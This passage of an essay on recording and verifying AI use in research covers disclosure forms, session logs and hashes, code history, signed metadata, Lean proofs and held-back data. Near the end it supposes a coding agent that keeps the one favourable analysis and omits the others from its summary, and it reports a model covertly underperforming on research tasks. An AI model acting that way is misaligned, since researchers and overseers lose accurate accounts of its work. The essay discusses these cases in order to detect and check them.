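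SODA already required authors to disclose AI use. Kretschmer calls the policy vague and effectively useless, because it rarely led to discipline and only a few well-meaning authors wrote enough to be helpful. This is evidence against weak mandates, but it does not show that a detailed mandate would have kept out the dozen bad papers. People who submit a paper they haven't read may also be willing to lie on a longer form.

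More detailed disclosure could still make false statements easier to expose. Suppose a team had to name on the form which author had read each proof. A team that had read none of the proofs would have to put someone's name beside Lemma 14, and a reviewer could ask that person why the lemma needs its second assumption. A wrong answer would not prove that the author had lied, but it would give the organisers more to act on than a style detector does. Kretschmer doesn't claim that disclosure will solve the whole problem.

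In his own declaration, he reports using GPT-5.6 Sol to find historical examples and legal precedents, recall words and help with the bibliography, and says he wrote all the text himself. Honest authors can provide this kind of detail, and a sceptical reader would then know to check the history and the references first.

### Records kept during the work

Authors usually write declarations from memory after the work is over, whereas a provenance record preserves evidence as the work proceeds. Five kinds of record could support or replace an author's statement about AI, though some of them are closer to declarations than to provenance records.

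| Record | What it contains | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution taxonomy | Tasks chosen from a fixed list | Authors | Usually at submission |
| Structured AI-use statement | Tool, version, purpose and checks, in fields that software can read | Authors or publisher | At submission or publication |
| Prompts and logs | Instructions, replies, and an agent's actions | The AI software | During the work |
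| Code history | Each saved change, with a name and a time | Version-control software | During the work |
| Signed metadata | A claim about where a file came from, tied to the file | A camera, instrument or program | When it creates or edits the file |

A taxonomy gives authors a common vocabulary for disclosing AI use. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026), a draft supported by the International Science Council, proposes 18 tasks, from idea generation through code, data cleaning and translation to editing. Authors would report AI's part in a task if someone in their field would reasonably need to know about it to understand the research or judge its reliability. Unlike STM's classification, this list covers the research as well as the manuscript. But an author can tick "data cleaning" falsely as easily as write a false sentence about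 it, and an honest author may have forgotten what the agent did months earlier.

Weaver and colleagues also give examples of how authors might describe their checks. In the weakest, the authors say only that they reviewed and edited everything the AI generated. In a better one, a named author reran all the analyses with established scripts and compared the results with the raw data. The name matters because an investigator then knows whom to ask.

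Structured statements put AI disclosures where software can find them. A dedicated field would have let He and Bu count every declaration instead of searching for likely wordings. The University of Göttingen's *AI Transparency Requirements for Journal Submissions* promotes AI Usage Cards, which record the tools, versions, purposes and checks in a standard format. For mathematicians, CTAN's *mathAIdisclose* page offers a 2026 add-on to the typesetting system LaTeX that links each disclosure to a lemma, theorem or definition.

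*AI Content Disclosure for HTML*, a draft from the W3C AI Content Disclosure Community Group, proposes web page tags for recording how much AI was involved in a passage. The tags can also name the model and link to the prompt. They are not part of the HTML standard. Tags make declarations easier to count and search, but an author can still enter false information.

### Logs that nobody has time to read

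A log of the AI session is better evidence, because the software writes it during the work and it may contain things the author has forgotten or never noticed. JMIR Publications asks authors to keep their complete prompts, responses and transcripts, and to submit every conversation used in preparing the manuscript as an appendix. Its editors may also ask for prompts and responses when they need them, so JMIR apparently doesn't expect every author to have supplied them.

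A saved transcript is an ordinary file, and its author can delete a line or leave out a whole session. She could also do the work in one conversation and then stage a more respectable one for the appendix. A partial remedy is to deposit a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one comma produces a different hash. The procedure would go like this:

1. At the end of each session, the author's software calculates the hash of the log.
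2. It sends the hash to an independent service, which records the date.
3. If an editor later asks for the log, the author hands it over.
4. The editor recalculates the hash and compares it with the deposited one.

A matching hash shows that the log existed by the deposit date and hasn't been changed since, but not that the record is complete. An author who ran ten sessions could deposit all ten hashes and hand over only the most flattering log, unless the editor asked about the other nine. If she deposited only that log's hash, the editor wouldn't know there were other sessions to ask about.

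Hashes also help with confidentiality, because an author can deposit one without revealing anything in the log. Logs may contain patients' details, unpublished ideas or a company's trade secrets. A conversation in which a doctor pasted in ten case histories, for example, would not belong in JMIR's appendix. Weaver and colleagues ask researchers whether such records should be included in the article, deposited in a repository, given to anyone who asks, or shown only to investigators. Showing full logs only to investigators seems best, because readers rarely need them and investigators can examine them under confidentiality rules.

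Someone would still have to read the log. The session that produced Alman and Vassilevska Williams's core algorithm ran to 16 million tokens, or about 12 million words at three-quarters of a word per token. A person reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need 20 weeks to finish it. Anthropic did not publish the session with the paper, and few referees would have wanted it to. An author whose agent runs for a few days may be the first person who ought to read the log, but may also give up before anyone else would.

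An editor could have another AI summarise the log, but the summary might depend on which model he picked. Agents4Science gave three LLM reviewers the same instructions, and their average scores ranged from 2.3 to 4.2 out of 6. One of them called a paper "technically flawless", although the human reviewer suspected that its authors had selected the positive results. Current models are better, but an editor should still search the log for specific events, such as every command that deleted rows from the data, and read those passages himself.

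### Code history and signed files

Programmers usually keep their code under version control, which records the lines changed in each save, along with a name, a time and a short message. If the epidemiologist in São Paulo had her coding agent save its work this way at every step, a reviewer could find the step where it began to drop nurses with missing readings. He would read perhaps a dozen lines instead of a whole conversation.

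The history is weaker as evidence of who wrote the code. In Git, the most common system, users set the name and date and can rewrite the history before they share it. An agent working on the epidemiologist's computer may save everything under her name. If she uploads the project to an outside host as she goes, the host's record of when each version arrived is harder to fake, but it would not show that she had copied a function from a chatbot in another window.

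Signed metadata uses cryptography to address the problem of names and dates. The best-known system is C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity). A microscope camera that supported it would calculate a hash of each image, attach a claim such as "captured by this device at 14:05", and sign both with a secret key. Anyone could use the matching public key to verify that the device had signed the claim and that the image had not changed. Editing software could add its own signed entry for each alteration. The W3C group notes that C2PA can also cover text and regions within a file.

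A cryptographic signature in an image's metadata would be much better evidence than a caption for a journal that forbids AI-altered images. But it proves only who signed the claim about the image's origin, so a dishonest owner of a signing key could sign a false claim. A camera can also produce a valid signature for a photograph of a screen displaying an AI-generated cell. Software may strip the metadata when it converts a file, so a missing signature is not evidence of fraud. A signature on a finished manuscript wouldn't show whether the author developed the argument or retyped it from a chatbot's answer.

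Article 50 of the EU's AI Act will make some machine-readable marks more common. According to the W3C group's summary, it requires AI providers to mark generated output so that software can detect it. People who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. That exception may cover many journal articles.

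Figures on how many researchers keep any of these records are scarce. In OUP's survey, only 36% kept any record of their AI use, and an informal list of tools would presumably have counted. Most authors would therefore be unprepared if journals required complete logs now. A journal could start with the uses that can change a result, and ask for the code history and final prompts only where an AI analysed or labelled the data. Weaver and colleagues also want a standard that is no harder to follow for researchers whose institutions offer little support, which is a reason not to require expensive signing equipment.

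### What a machine-checked proof settles

In mathematics, people can check a proof without any of these records. To use Lean for this, someone writes the theorem, its definitions and its proof in Lean's formal language. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, then verifies that each step follows from the rules of logic, and it rejects an invalid step whether a person or an AI wrote it. Authors can leave a marked gap or add an assumption, but Lean can list everything that a finished theorem assumes.

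A formal check can make disclosure of AI use less important for judging whether a proof is correct. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* doesn't specify in its acknowledgement which proofs the AI helped with, but Lean files were released for its shortest-path results, so readers have little reason to care when judging whether those results are correct. A detailed account of an unchecked proof would tell them more about how it was produced but less about whether it is right.

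A person still has to compare the formal statement with the claim in the paper. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can mean something unintended. Statements about speed are especially easy to get wrong because they depend on how the computer is defined. Alman and Vassilevska Williams assume a machine that handles numbers of limited length in one step. If a formal definition allowed numbers of any length, some hard problems would look easier than they are, and Lean would still accept the proof. The statement and definitions that a person has to check are often short, though, even when the proof runs to thousands of lines.

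A reader should also check which theorems the formal proof covers. Anthropic's Lean files for the same paper include the main results for lists and networks with whole-number values, and everything those results rely on. The authors' list of formalised theorems doesn't include the versions for real numbers or the faster method for networks whose links all have equal length, so those still rest on ordinary proofs.

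Checking a proof in Lean doesn't establish who deserves credit or whether the theorem is new. According to Aaronson, Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. Anthropic's proof gives the stronger bound. Dated logs might show whether the two companies worked independently, which can't be determined from the proofs alone.

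A proof can also be correct without anyone understanding it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* values proofs for both the certainty and the understanding they provide. About 60 researchers and policymakers began work on it at a meeting in Leiden, and Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* lists disclosure of AI use and peer review of all papers among the declaration's main demands. In September, Landymore (2026) reported in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved...* that mathematicians were still struggling to follow OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. People who simplify an AI's proof therefore deserve to be listed as authors. Khanna, Putterman and Song may not have had the main ideas, but other people can learn from the version they wrote.

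### Comparable checks for data

No program can verify a study of nurses the way Lean verifies a proof, because the study's conclusion depends on facts about the nurses. Some parts of the study can still be checked regardless of who did the work.

The nearest equivalent for code is a test of what the script must do. The epidemiologist could make the program stop unless the merged file contains as many nurses as the original. The test works equally well on her code and on an agent's. As with a formal theorem, somebody has to choose the right condition, because a script could keep every nurse and still swap the day and night shifts.

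Held-back data can protect against a different mistake, which is taking a chance result for a real effect. An agent can analyse a dataset in a hundred ways overnight. If night shifts have no effect, a hundred independent tests at the 5% level would have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one false discovery, compared with 40% for the heart drug's ten outcomes.

Suppose a data archive withholds the records of a third of the nurses. The epidemiologist develops her analysis on the rest and submits one final script, which the archive runs once on the withheld records. A false finding has only a 5% chance of appearing again, however many analyses she or the agent tried, and she doesn't have to declare the number. The method requires enough nurses to split and an archive that refuses her a second run.

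Held-back data won't reveal an error that affects every record. If the blood pressure monitor on the night ward reads ten points too high, both groups of nurses will show the same false effect. Signed readings would prove only that the monitor produced them. To find the fault, somebody would have to test the monitor or repeat the study in another hospital with different equipment. That is slow and expensive, which is the main reason records of origin will matter for longer in medicine than in mathematics.

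### What authors cannot report

Authors can declare only what they know. Suppose the coding agent tries four ways of filling in missing blood pressure readings, keeps the one that makes night shifts look harmful, and mentions only that one in its summary. The epidemiologist can truthfully declare that an agent wrote the code and that she reran it, without knowing about the other three. The agent may have left them out simply because they seemed unimportant. But OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models had done worse work on some research tasks without disclosing it.

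An author can describe her own checks more reliably than she can describe everything the AI did. Weaver and colleagues ask whether authors should also state what they could not check, which few current rules require. The epidemiologist might write: "A coding agent chose how to handle missing readings. We reran the final script and repeated the analysis without the affected nurses. We did not read the full log and do not know which other methods the agent tried." A reviewer who read this would ask for the log, or for the results under the other methods.
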